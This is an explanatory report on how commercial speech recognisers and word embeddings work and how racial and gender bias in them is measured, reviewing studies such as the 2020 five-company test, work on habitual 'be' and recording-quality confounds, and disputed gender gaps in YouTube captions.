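# Racial and gender bias in commercial speech recognition and word embeddings

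## How speech recognition and word embeddings work, and how bias in them is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text. It is used for video captions, phone dictation and first drafts of clinical notes. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that five commercial ASR systems had error rates roughly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs that search, sort or classify text compute with these lists instead of the spelled-out words. In word embeddings that Google had trained on news articles, other researchers found a "gender direction", a line from "he" to "she" along which the positions of many occupations matched gender stereotypes.

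The findings of bias in speech recognition and word embeddings rest on quite different measurements, although people often cite them together as examples of biased AI. The conclusions each finding supports depend on how the systems work.

### From sound to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that the first machine to recognise speech was Radio Rex, a toy from the 1920s. A spring pushed a celluloid dog forward when a sound had enough energy at 500 hertz, close to a resonant frequency of the vowel in "Rex". Because vocal tracts differ in length, they resonate at different frequencies, so a spring tuned to one frequency presumably worked better for some speakers than for others.

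Later recognisers worked with probabilities. In the design that Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, call classical, software first cuts the audio into short slices and computes features of the sound in each. An acoustic model, trained on transcribed recordings, gives the probability of those slices for any candidate string of words. A language model, trained on text, gives the probability of the word string itself, before any audio comes in. The program then searches for the words W that, for the audio X, make this product as large as possible:

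P(X | W) × P(W)

Suppose a speaker says "doctor" with a weak "t". The acoustic model may give "docker" the higher probability, but "at the doctor" is far more common in ordinary text than "at the docker", so the product of the acoustic and language model probabilities will usually still favour "doctor". The same calculation disadvantages a speaker whose phrasing is rare in the training text. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, attribute errors both to unfamiliar wording, which fits the language model badly, and to an unfamiliar accent, voice or speaking rate, which fits the acoustic model badly. They trained a Dutch recogniser of the classical type on 483 hours of speech from the Netherlands only, then ran it on teenagers reading aloud. It got about 17 to 23 words in a hundred wrong for teenagers from four regions of the Netherlands,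 and about 40 for teenagers from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

By the early 2020s most new recognisers were "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network was trained as a whole on recordings and their transcripts. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, appears most often in research on bias. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts. Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, as a chart of energy by frequency with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Half of the network, the encoder, converts the chart into a series of vectors. The other half, the decoder, outputs the transcript piece by piece, using those vectors and the text it has already produced.

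The decoder still contains a language model, but nobody can inspect or replace it separately. Radford and colleagues saw one consequence of this while developing Whisper. Early versions tended to output plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, with no basis in the audio, because many of the training transcripts included the speaker's name. The team fixed this by training the model briefly on transcripts without speakers' names.

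The newest design uses a large language model, the kind of text-predicting network behind chatbots, as the decoder. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which an encoder reduces the audio to 12.5 vectors per second, a small network converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model produces the transcript. Tencent's Hy ASR 3.0 has the same layout and also accepts a list of expected names or a summary of the conversation (*Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report*, 2026). Training on a large amount of text should help the language model with names and noisy passages, but it might also make the model worse at transcribing speech unlike that text, most of which is standard written English. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) test this concern in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*

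The Qwen team trained its encoder on about 40 million hours of machine-transcribed speech. Tencent's engineers had several existing recognisers transcribe each recording, combined the outputs by vote and threw out samples that looked unreliable. If the older recognisers make more errors on some group of speakers, the new model could learn those errors from the combined transcripts, and the filter could discard that group's recordings more often. This is an inference from the design, and neither report measures it.

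### Counting errors

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the output with a reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "she is at the doctor today" and the recogniser outputs "he at the docker today". It has made two substitutions ("he" for "she" and "docker" for "doctor") and one deletion ("is"). Three errors in six words give a WER of 0.5, or 50%. A lower WER is better. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) points out that WER can exceed 100%, because extra words in the output count as errors but do not add to the number of words spoken.

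The three errors in the example count equally toward WER but affect the meaning very differently. Any reader can restore the missing "is", but "he" for "she" may make the sentence seem to be about someone else, and "docker" obscures its main point. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a patient says "there is some extra bleeding" and the transcript has "isn't" for "is". Only one word in five is wrong, but the meaning is reversed. For the study, two clinicians rated 298 mistranscribed patient utterances by how much the errors affected understanding of the patient's condition, and WER correlated poorly with their ratings. A gap in WER between two groups therefore does not show which words were mistranscribed for each group, and two groups with equal WER may still receive unequal service.

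WER also depends on the reference transcript. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and format before scoring, such as how contractions are spaced, cut WER by up to half on several datasets. Transcripts can also differ in how faithfully they record what a speaker said. Feng and colleagues report anecdotally that the transcribers of one Dutch collection seemed to correct children's slips but write down those of non-native adults word for word, which would by itself make the recogniser look worse on the adults.

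An overall WER is a poor measure of accuracy for any one group. Hy ASR 3.0 has an average WER of 5.22% across a set of public English tests. On one of them, speeches from the European Parliament, its WER is 5.84% on the ordinary recordings and 15.27% on the accented ones. The average had improved slightly from the preview version's 5.28%, even though the WER on the accented speech had risen slightly from 14.75%.

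After measuring the WER for each group, researchers must choose how to state the gap, and that choice can determine what they conclude. Ginjala and colleagues ran nine recognisers on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of recordings from speakers in the United States. Here are two of them, an older model and a recent one.

| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Difference | Ratio |
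|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

The gap has shrunk by almost two thirds when measured as a difference, but has nearly doubled when measured as a ratio. Both results are correct. The difference is the number of extra errors per hundred words for Black speakers, which is probably what matters most to someone dictating a letter. The ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors fall, and it climbs steeply as the better-served group's error rate approaches zero. A ratio of correctly transcribed words instead shows the gap narrowing, with Black speakers moving from 79% of the white figure to 94%. A ratio near 1 can also occur when a recogniser is bad for everybody. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing each group's own WER along with any ratio, since a reader needs both rates to interpret it.

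A group's WER also depends on how errors are averaged. If one speaker has 90 errors in 900 words and another has 40 in 100, pooling all the words gives a WER of 13%, while averaging the two speakers' rates gives 25%. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue for averaging by speaker, because otherwise whoever talks most dominates the result, and because clips from the same person are not independent observations. They also calculate that detecting a gap of 10 points between groups, where individuals within a group typically vary by 15, requires about 35 speakers per group. Longer recordings cannot make up for having too few speakers.

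### African American English, race and accent

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, some only in certain settings. Speakers can leave out "is" where standard English could shorten it to "'s", so "she's at the doctor" can become "she at the doctor". They do not drop it from the end of "I know where she is", where standard English cannot shorten it either. An unchanging "be" marks habit, so "she be at the doctor" means that she is often there, whether or not she is there now. In pronunciation, speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes", and may pronounce a final "th" as "f".

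These features affect error counts. If a speaker says "she at the doctor today" and a recogniser outputs "she is at the doctor today", the added "is" counts as an insertion error, even though the transcript looks good. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (Ngueajio and Washington, 2022) reviews an experiment in which Joshua Martin and Kevin Tang compared 376 uses of habitual "be" with 2,974 other uses of the word, using recordings from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews. DeepSpeech and Google's cloud recogniser both did worse on habitual "be" and on the words around it. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to a social norm that treats one variety as correct and others as improper, which speech technology reproduces when its training recordings favour the prestigious variety.

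Studies do not always distinguish between race, dialect and accent, which are easy to confuse. Race is a social category, usually self-reported in datasets. A dialect is a variety of a language, including its grammar and vocabulary, while an accent is only pronunciation. A Black speaker may use no African American English grammar and still have an accent that a recogniser handles badly, or may have neither. The kind of recording limits what a test can detect. In interviews such as CORAAL's, people choose their own words, so both grammar and accent can affect recognition. In Fair-Speech, as Ginjala and colleagues describe it, everyone reads the same sentences, so a gap in accuracy between groups cannot come from grammar, but it could still come from pronunciation, voice quality or a cheaper microphone.

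Group labels also overlap, so a gap that appears under one label may reflect another. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper's largest model had a WER of 8.2% on Fair-Speech for people whose first language was English and 3.8% for people whose first language was Mandarin. This is probably because, as they suggest, the native English speakers in this collection are disproportionately Black and Native American. Herron and colleagues warn against interpreting gender gaps in the same data without checking race, since the men are much more likely than the women to be Black.

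### Words as lists of numbers

Word embeddings rely on the observation that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. The lecture slides *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2022) give the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both tend to occur near "eye" and "examined". The simplest way to represent a word's neighbours as numbers is to count them. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, describes a table with a row and a column for every word. Each cell holds the number of times the column word appears within, say, four words of the row word, and each row is a vector for its word.

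Such rows are very long and consist mostly of zeros. Word2vec, the method behind the Google News vectors, produces vectors of only a few hundred numbers. It assigns random numbers to every word, then goes through a large body of text, predicting which words occur near each other. After each prediction, it adjusts the numbers slightly so that they predict true neighbours more strongly and randomly paired words less strongly. The program receives no definitions of words. It learns which occupations appear near "she" and which near "he" in the same way as it learns any other pattern in the text.

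To compare two vectors v and w, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that a word does not score high just because its numbers are large. The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). Suppose "doctor" occurs 8 times near "hospital" and once near "ship", which gives it the vector (8, 1), and the same counts give (9, 2) for "nurse" and (1, 7) for "docker". The cosine of "doctor" and "nurse" is then 74 / (8.06 × 9.22), about 0.996, and the cosine of "doctor" and "docker" is 15 / (8.06 × 7.07), about 0.26.

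Word2vec gives a word one vector for all its uses, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share a vector. Modern text embedding models take in a whole sentence or document. A neural network computes a vector for each word based on the words around it, then combines these into one vector for the passage, often by averaging. Developers train the network on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, so that the two texts' vectors have a high cosine similarity. These models are now widely used to search documents and match résumés to jobs. Texts with high similarity can still differ in meaning. Ellis and colleagues caution that cosine similarity may not capture the difference between "some mild pain" and "no mild pain".

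### Unequal accuracy and stereotyped association

A recogniser with a higher WER for one group is biased in the sense that it works less well for those people. Bias in an embedding can instead mean associating a group with a role, as when "nurse" lies close to "she". Lin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between allocative harms, which withhold resources or opportunities, and representational harms, which affect how society regards a group. They class a recogniser's poor service to some speakers as an allocative harm, while stereotyping is a clear example of a representational one. Speech systems can also stereotype. Some programs that generate speech tend to use a female voice for a prompt about a nurse when no voice is specified.

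Anyone with the recording can check whether a transcript is correct, but there is no correct value for the cosine similarity between the vectors for "nurse" and "she". Most nurses are women, and a sceptic can fairly say that the vectors accurately summarise the text and perhaps the world. Calling them biased requires a premise about how they are used, for example that a program that ranks job applicants should not apply a pattern about a group to an individual. That premise is easy to defend for hiring, but harder to defend for a historian studying how newspapers wrote about nurses.

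Researchers can measure each kind of bias in the component itself or in a system that uses it. Intrinsic measures use the WER of the transcripts or the cosines between the vectors. Downstream measures use the system's decisions, such as the score an applicant receives or the occupation a classifier assigns. The result of one measure does not imply the result of the other. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) notes that a lower WER does not necessarily improve the tasks that use the transcripts. The extra errors for one group may all fall on words that the next program discards, or a few may fall on the one word its output depends on. A classifier built on embeddings has its own weights, which can cancel the gender direction or magnify it. An intrinsic result is therefore a good reason to test the larger system, but harm to the people affected by that system's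 decisions remains an inference until someone tests it.

### Components inside other systems

The main reason to treat speech recognition and word embeddings together is that few people ever look at an embedding, and many transcripts go straight into another program. Even when people do look, a transcript doesn't mark the places where the recogniser had little evidence, and people can't interpret a vector by looking at it. Different companies often supply the parts of a system. Lin and colleagues observe that when such a system fails a speaker, no single party is answerable and the speaker has no clear place to seek a correction. They also cite Joshua Martin and Kelly Wright's argument that people who act on a faulty transcript are more likely to blame the speaker than the software.

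The two technologies have also begun to merge. In Hy ASR 3.0, the network between the encoder and the language model converts sound into vectors in the same space as the language model's word embeddings. More commonly, the two run one after the other. A clinic might use a recogniser to transcribe its phone messages and an embedding model to sort them by topic. If the recogniser produced "he at the docker today" instead of "she is at the doctor today", the message's vector would be somewhat nearer to shipping. A staff member who found the message under the wrong topic would have no way of telling that the error began with a wrongly transcribed consonant.

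## The 2020 test of five commercial speech recognisers on Black and white speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues published the best-known evidence of racial bias in speech recognition in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on excerpts from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, which linguists had recorded for other purposes. Rachael Tatman and Conner Kasten had found higher error rates for Black speakers in Microsoft's Bing recogniser and YouTube's captions three years earlier.

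Stanford News, in *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, reported that the team ran its tests in spring 2019. Four of the companies sold speech recognition as an online service. To test Apple's free recogniser, the team built an app that used it. The companies do not disclose whether Siri, Alexa and their other products run on the same versions. The results therefore apply to the recognisers available to outside developers in 2019, and may not apply to the voice assistants.

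The Black speakers came from three sites in CORAAL: Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, in western New York. The white speakers, from Stanford's Voices of California collection, lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County. Experts had already transcribed both sets of interviews by hand. The team cut out passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, and kept those with generally good sound. They deleted "um", "uh" and swear words from all the transcripts because recognisers treat them differently. They also respelled "aks" as "ask", since no recogniser outputs that spelling.

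The two sets of speakers differed in age and gender, both of which affect error rates. The team used age, gender and excerpt length to estimate how likely each excerpt was to come from a Black speaker, then paired excerpts from the two groups with nearly equal estimates. This left 2,141 excerpts per group, averaging 17 seconds each, or 19.8 hours of speech across both groups. The pairing did not balance region or recording equipment, and this became the main objection.

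### Error rates by company, gender and city

The five recognisers had an average word error rate (WER) of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Even Microsoft's rate for Black speakers was higher than Apple's for white speakers. Apple's recogniser may have done worst because it transcribed speech as it arrived, while the others seem to have processed each excerpt as a whole.

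The published standard errors are half a percentage point or less, which probably overstates the precision. They appear to have been calculated as if every excerpt were independent, although the average Black speaker contributed about 30 excerpts and the average white speaker about 50. If error rates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points across speakers, the figure Herron and colleagues use for planning such tests, the standard error of the gap between the 73 Black and 42 white speakers is about 3 points. The 16-point gap is more than five times that, so chance in the selection of speakers is unlikely to explain it.

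The gap in the share of very bad transcripts was larger. WER exceeded 50% for 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suggest treating such transcripts as unusable. The ratio of about fourteen to one depends on the 50% threshold, which is an assumption, but someone who relies on captions would notice if nearly a quarter of passages had most words wrong. The team also warned of harm from automated job interviews and court transcripts, but this is an inference, since they tested only the accuracy of transcripts.

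Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, against 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. Earlier research had also found more errors for men in conversation, probably because they speak more informally, shortening sounds and hesitating more. But the gap between men and women was much wider among the Black speakers, even after the team adjusted for age and excerpt length.

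The results also varied widely by place.

| Place | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville (Black speakers) | 21 | 38% | 0.19 | Cassette, 2004 |
| Washington, DC (Black speakers) | 39 | 31% | 0.088 | Digital, 2016 |
| Rochester (Black speakers) | 13 | 20% | 0.047 | Digital, 2016 |
| Sacramento (white speakers) | 17 | 18% | not measured | Digital, 2014 |
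| Humboldt County (white speakers) | 25 | 15% | not measured | Digital, 2017 |

The recognisers did almost as well on Black speakers in Rochester as on white speakers in Sacramento. The Rochester sample had only thirteen Black speakers, too few to represent the city, but the result suggests that recognisers don't perform equally badly for all Black speakers.

### The search for a cause

Dialect density, the fourth column of the table, measures how much African American English a speaker uses. A linguist listened to 150 excerpts, 50 from each of the three CORAAL sites, counted the features of African American pronunciation and grammar in each, and divided that count by the number of words in the excerpt. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist counted three features of pronunciation: a missing "t" at the end of "at",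 a "d"-like sound at the start of "that" and a weakened "r" in "Enterprise". The two features of grammar were "name" without its plural "s" and "done" to mark a completed change. Five features in 13 words give a density of about 0.38, twice the Princeville average.

Dialect density follows the same order as word error rate across the three places, and excerpts with higher density tended to have more errors. Men's speech also had a higher density than women's, 0.13 against 0.096. These results suggest that dialect matters more than race itself, but they do not show which part of the dialect causes the errors. A recogniser could lack the words, assign low probability to the phrasing, or match the sounds badly.

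The team examined vocabulary first, because a recogniser cannot output a word it does not have. The companies do not publish their word lists, so the team collected every word that each recogniser produced for any speaker. Google's list had 8,852 words and covered 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used. The other recognisers' lists also covered 98 to 99% for both groups, so missing words cannot explain the gap.

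To test phrasing, the team used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the words in order and gives a probability for each one, based on those before it. For a passage of N words x₁ to x_N, the perplexity is

exp( −1/(N − 1) × [log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})] )

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the second word of a three-word phrase a probability of 1/4 and the third word 1/9, its perplexity is the square root of 4 × 9, which is 6. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen among six equally likely words each time.

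Since the commercial language models were not available, the team used three public ones as stand-ins. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers (lower is better), even though it did much worse on African American grammar. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor", and removing "are" from "where are they from" raised the perplexity from 20 to 570. The average was probably better for Black speakers because they used fewer different words, 5,651 against 6,280, which makes the next word easier to guess.

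The stand-ins may differ from the companies' own models, but a simple count also suggests that grammar had a limited role. On average, each of the 150 excerpts had 47 words, 3.5 features of African American pronunciation and only half a feature of African American grammar, or about one grammatical feature per hundred words. The gap in WER was 16 errors per hundred words, so grammar could account for it only if each grammatical feature caused about 15 extra errors.

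Finally, the team looked for identical phrases spoken by a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. They found 206, each five to eight words long, such as "and then a lot of the". Any gap in accuracy between the Black and white speakers on these phrases must come from how they said them.

| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
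| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 points | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 points | 2.1 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 points | 2.3 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 points | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 points | 1.9 |
| Average | 19.4% | 9.6% | 9.8 points | 2.0 |

The ratio between the two groups' error rates is 2.0 on these phrases and 1.8 on the full excerpts, but the difference shrinks from 16 points to about 10. Koenecke and colleagues describe the race gap as equally large, which is true only of the ratio. Short strings of common words are easier to recognise whoever says them, and the error rate fell by almost half for both groups. The comparison shows that sound alone is enough to produce a twofold gap, but not that it accounts for all 16 points, because phrases that both groups used are unlikely to contain much African American grammar.

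The team concluded that the problem was mainly in the acoustic models, and that the companies had probably trained them on too little speech from Black people. The second conclusion is reasonable, but it is a guess, since the companies had not published what they trained on.

### Habitual "be"

An average error rate over whole excerpts is a poor guide to how well recognisers handle the few places where African American grammar occurs. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied one feature of that grammar, habitual "be". If a recogniser turns "I be in my office by 7:30", which describes a habit, into "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which is a promise, the change counts as only one word error.

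Their comparison avoids some problems of the five-company test. Every speaker was Black, all the recordings came from CORAAL, and "be" sounds the same whether or not it is habitual. A transcription counted as correct only if it preserved the type of "be" as well as the word, so "I'll be" for a habitual "I be" was wrong. Google's recogniser transcribed non-habitual uses correctly 72% of the time and habitual uses 33% of the time. For DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, the figures were 39% and 8%.

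Google's WER was 55% on the words before a habitual "be" and 37% on the words before other uses of "be". For the words after, it was 48% and 35%. One wrong word can make the language model more likely to choose others. Martin and Tang adjusted for this, and for speaking rate, background noise, the amount of context and the individual speaker. After these adjustments, habitual "be" was still harder for both recognisers than other uses, but its separate effect on neighbouring words was less consistent.

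Giving Google's recogniser the speaker's whole turn, instead of one stretch between pauses, raised its accuracy on ordinary "be" to 77% but lowered it on habitual "be" to 29%. The extra context may have strengthened the language model's bias towards standard constructions. But DeepSpeech improved on both, so this explanation may not hold for every recogniser.

These results qualify but do not overturn the conclusion about acoustic models. The 376 habitual uses of "be" came from about 105 hours of interviews, fewer than four an hour, so they can have added little to the average WER. Errors on them may still matter when a speaker describes a routine to a doctor or an employer, because the transcript can lose the word that marks the action as habitual.

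### Cassette tapes and a documentary film

Comparing identical phrases removes differences in wording, but not differences in the room, microphone and recorder. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, argue that these recording differences could account for part of the gap. CORAAL combines interviews that several teams recorded with different equipment. When Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's Whisper on short clips from the collection, WER was 56% for Princeville and 25 to 27% for two places in Georgia, where they expected similar speech. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette and the Georgia ones digitally.

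Li and colleagues then found a documentary about Princeville, *This Side of The River*, for which a professional crew had interviewed residents. On 316 utterances by Black residents in the film, Whisper's WER was 29%, about half its rate on the tapes. They call the problem "confounding by provenance". A confounder affects the outcome and also differs between the groups being compared, so its effect looks like an effect of the group. Here, both the dialect and the sound quality depend on where an interview comes from.

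The film suggests that recording quality matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the tape. The people in it may not be the people in CORAAL, they may speak more carefully in front of a camera, and the editor may have chosen clear passages. Princeville's speech is also unusual in its wording. When Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the transcripts from each place and tested it on the others, the models from all the other places did worst on Princeville. The town with the poorest recordings in the 2020 test thus also had the most distinctive dialect, so some of the 27-point difference between tape and film could come from how people spoke.

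Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper on part of CORAAL, which lowered its average WER on clips from the rest of the collection from 34% to 27%. But on the film, a clean recording of Princeville residents, the fine-tuned model's WER was 82%, nearly three times the original model's. If it had learned to recognise African American English in general, it should have improved on the film too. It presumably learned patterns specific to CORAAL, such as its transcription style.

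Koenecke and colleagues had disclosed that the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette and thought this unlikely to affect their main results, but they did not test it. The Washington interviews in their test were digital recordings from 2016 (Li and colleagues discuss a different, taped set of Washington interviews), and median WER there was 31%, compared with 15% and 18% in California. Weighting each site's median by its number of speakers gives a gap of about 15 points with Princeville and 12 without it. This calculation is crude because medians do not average exactly, but it suggests that the cassettes account for only a small part of the overall gap.

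Whisper's error rates also differed between places when the recordings were digital. On complete interviews, including the interviewers' speech, its WER was 14% for Rochester and 20% for the digital Washington recordings. Its WER on the taped Washington interviews was only slightly higher, at 22%, although the difference between taped and digital recordings was larger on short clips.

Digital recordings can still have poor sound. In CORAAL's interviews from the Lower East Side of Manhattan, interviewees had no microphone of their own, and Whisper's WER was 27%. Neither team compared the microphones or rooms in Washington with those in California. Human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL excerpts and 11% of the Californian ones, possibly because the CORAAL sound was poorer or the speech was less familiar to them. Removing questionable excerpts left the 2020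 results nearly unchanged. Martin and Tang found that background noise had no consistent effect on how well recognisers handled "be", though a noise measure can miss other faults, such as muffled sound.

All the Black speakers in the 2020 test lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, so part of the gap in error rates could be regional. The researchers acknowledged this possibility but gave two reasons to doubt it: errors rose with dialect density, and the two Californian sites had similar error rates despite being very different places. The second reason is weak because similar results within California don't show how the recognisers would handle white speakers in Washington or eastern North Carolina.

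### Black and white speakers from the same region

A linguistics project at the University of Washington has interviewed people from several ethnic groups in Washington State and recorded them at consistent quality. These interviews avoid the regional problem and most of the recording problem, but studies using them have included very few speakers.

Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022), in *Uneven success*, tested Microsoft's recogniser on part of this collection and found higher error rates for the nonwhite speakers. In an earlier talk on the same study, also titled *Uneven success*, Wassink (2021) gives figures for 16 people, three of them Black and four white. Researchers checked the transcripts by hand and classified the errors by the sounds involved. They counted 1.6 errors per hundred words for white speakers, 3.6 for Black speakers, 6.3 for members of the Yakama Nation and 6.6 for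 Mexican Americans. This measure differs from WER, so only the ratios can be compared with the 2020 test. The Black rate is again a little over twice the white rate. In the talk, however, Wassink lists only the Yakama and Mexican American rates as significantly different from the white rate.

About 70% of the errors occurred in conversation. The speakers also played word games and read a fable aloud, where more careful speech and a fixed text made errors less likely. The published article attributes 20% of all errors to known features of regional and ethnic pronunciation, such as saying "pen" like "pin".

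In 2022, Scott, Liang and colleagues tested the other four companies' recognisers on the same collection. They published the results in 2025 as *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*.

| Recogniser | White | Black | Yakama | Mexican American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
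| Average | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

The average gap between Black and white speakers is 5 points, a ratio of 1.3, much smaller than in the 2020 test. IBM has no gap. In *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors*, the master's thesis behind the article, Scott (2023) also tested IBM's previous model, which had a WER of 26% for Black speakers and 22% for white speakers. The newer model closed that gap, mostly by lowering the WER for Black speakers. On the same recordings of Mexican Americans, the newer model made 3,889 errors, up from 3,165 with the previous model.

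The overall gap could have been smaller than in 2020 because the recognisers were three years newer, or because the speakers were reading aloud, which prevents differences in grammar and encourages careful pronunciation. Scott counts the lack of conversation as a significant limitation. Chance could also explain the smaller gap. The article describes four speakers in each group, but the thesis, which has the same error counts, lists only three Black speakers, as does the article's count of dialect features. The article reports a highly significant difference between the groups, but one unusual voice among three could create or hide a gap of 5 points.

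Scott worked at Amazon at the time, though not on its speech recogniser, and disclosed this in the thesis. Amazon's recogniser had the lowest error rate for every group.

Scott and colleagues conclude that differences in pronunciation, especially of vowels, cause the disparity. They point to speakers who pronounce "caught" differently from "cot", or "pen" like "pin". Their counts give this little support. Thirteen of Apple's 1,854 errors on Black speakers and 10 of its 1,218 errors on white speakers coincided with one of the main dialect features they tracked. The method matched errors to a fixed list of features, so it may have missed many that a trained listener would catch, as the 20% share in the Microsoft study suggests. Pronunciation is still the most likely cause of a gap in read speech, but these data do not show which sounds are responsible.

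## YouTube captions and the disputed gap between women and men

YouTube captions videos automatically with Google's speech recognition software, and many uploaders never add their own captions. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, tested the automatic captions on 80 speakers, with eight men and eight women each from California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. Each had posted an "accent tag" video, a popular format in which people say where they come from and then read out words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caramel", "pajamas" and "New Orleans". A listener with phonetic training checked the captions for the word list.

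The word error rate was higher for women than for men, and the difference was statistically reliable (t = 3.5 with 78 degrees of freedom). With 40 women and 40 men, the averages were about 0.8 standard deviations apart. If error rates follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen woman would have worse captions than a randomly chosen man about 70% of the time. An earlier, smaller analysis by Tatman covered 1,500 words in 50 videos. According to the Eticas Foundation, YouTube captioned 47% of women's words correctly in that analysis and 60% of men's.

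The gender gap was widest in New Zealand and New England, and women did not reliably get more accurate captions than men in any of the five places. Scottish speakers had the highest error rates. Market size does not explain this, because New Zealand has fewer people than Scotland but had the second-lowest error rate.

A word list is an unusually hard test because isolated words give a language model no context and people pronounce the listed words in several ways. The result may therefore not carry over to ordinary talk. Tatman adjusted for the year of upload, since YouTube's recogniser improved over the five years the videos span. But with only one recording of each person, no adjustment could separate the effect of the voice from that of the microphone.

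Tatman also tested whether pitch caused the gap by recording one woman reading the list and shifting the recording's pitch up and down by as much as 60 hertz. YouTube made 9 errors in 434 words across the seven versions, and pitch had no reliable effect. With so few errors and only one voice, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect.

In the same year, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing recogniser on speakers of four American dialects and found no reliable gender gap in either system. YouTube's error rates did differ reliably by dialect and by race, and were lowest for speakers of General American and for white speakers. Bing's also differed between dialects and ethnic groups, but those differences could have been due to chance. The study did not reproduce Tatman's earlier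 result, which is the best-known evidence that captions are worse for women, though this does not prove that there is no gap.

### Recognisers that do better on women

Twelve years earlier, *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?* (Adda-Decker and Lamel, 2005) had found the opposite. It used 20 hours of American English and French speech, some from prepared broadcasts and some from spontaneous telephone calls. WER was lower for women in every condition, by 0.7% to 7%. In 4,000 hours of training recordings, women kept more consistently to standard pronunciations, while men used more filled pauses ("um") and repeated more words. The five-company test of 2020 also found more errors for men in both racial groups, with the most for Black men.

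The Dutch recogniser that Feng and colleagues built had a WER of 5.5% for women and 5.4% for men on broadcast news. On telephone conversations, its WER was 17.9% for women and 23.2% for men. The software and its training data were the same in both tests, so the five-point gap must come from how the men and women spoke on the telephone, what they said, or how well the line carried their voices.

YouTube's captions have since shown a gap in the other direction. In *Fair or Fare?* (2024), Dubois, Holliday and colleagues ran 846 TED talks through YouTube, Facebook, Microsoft Stream and four videoconferencing services. Average WER was 7.6% for men and 5.9% for women. WER was higher for men on all seven platforms, by 2.1 points on YouTube, and the difference remained after adjustment for race, first language and speaking rate. YouTube and Microsoft told the researchers that the findings agreed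 with their internal testing.

The recogniser was newer than in Tatman's test, the words came in sentences, and the speakers were giving rehearsed talks on a stage. Nobody can say which of these changes reversed the result. Dubois and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that women choose a more formal style where they expect people to stereotype them, which would help a recogniser trained on standard speech. They also found no reliable difference between the 77 Black and 651 white speakers, and warn that rehearsed speech by prominent people probably hides a gap that casual speech would reveal.

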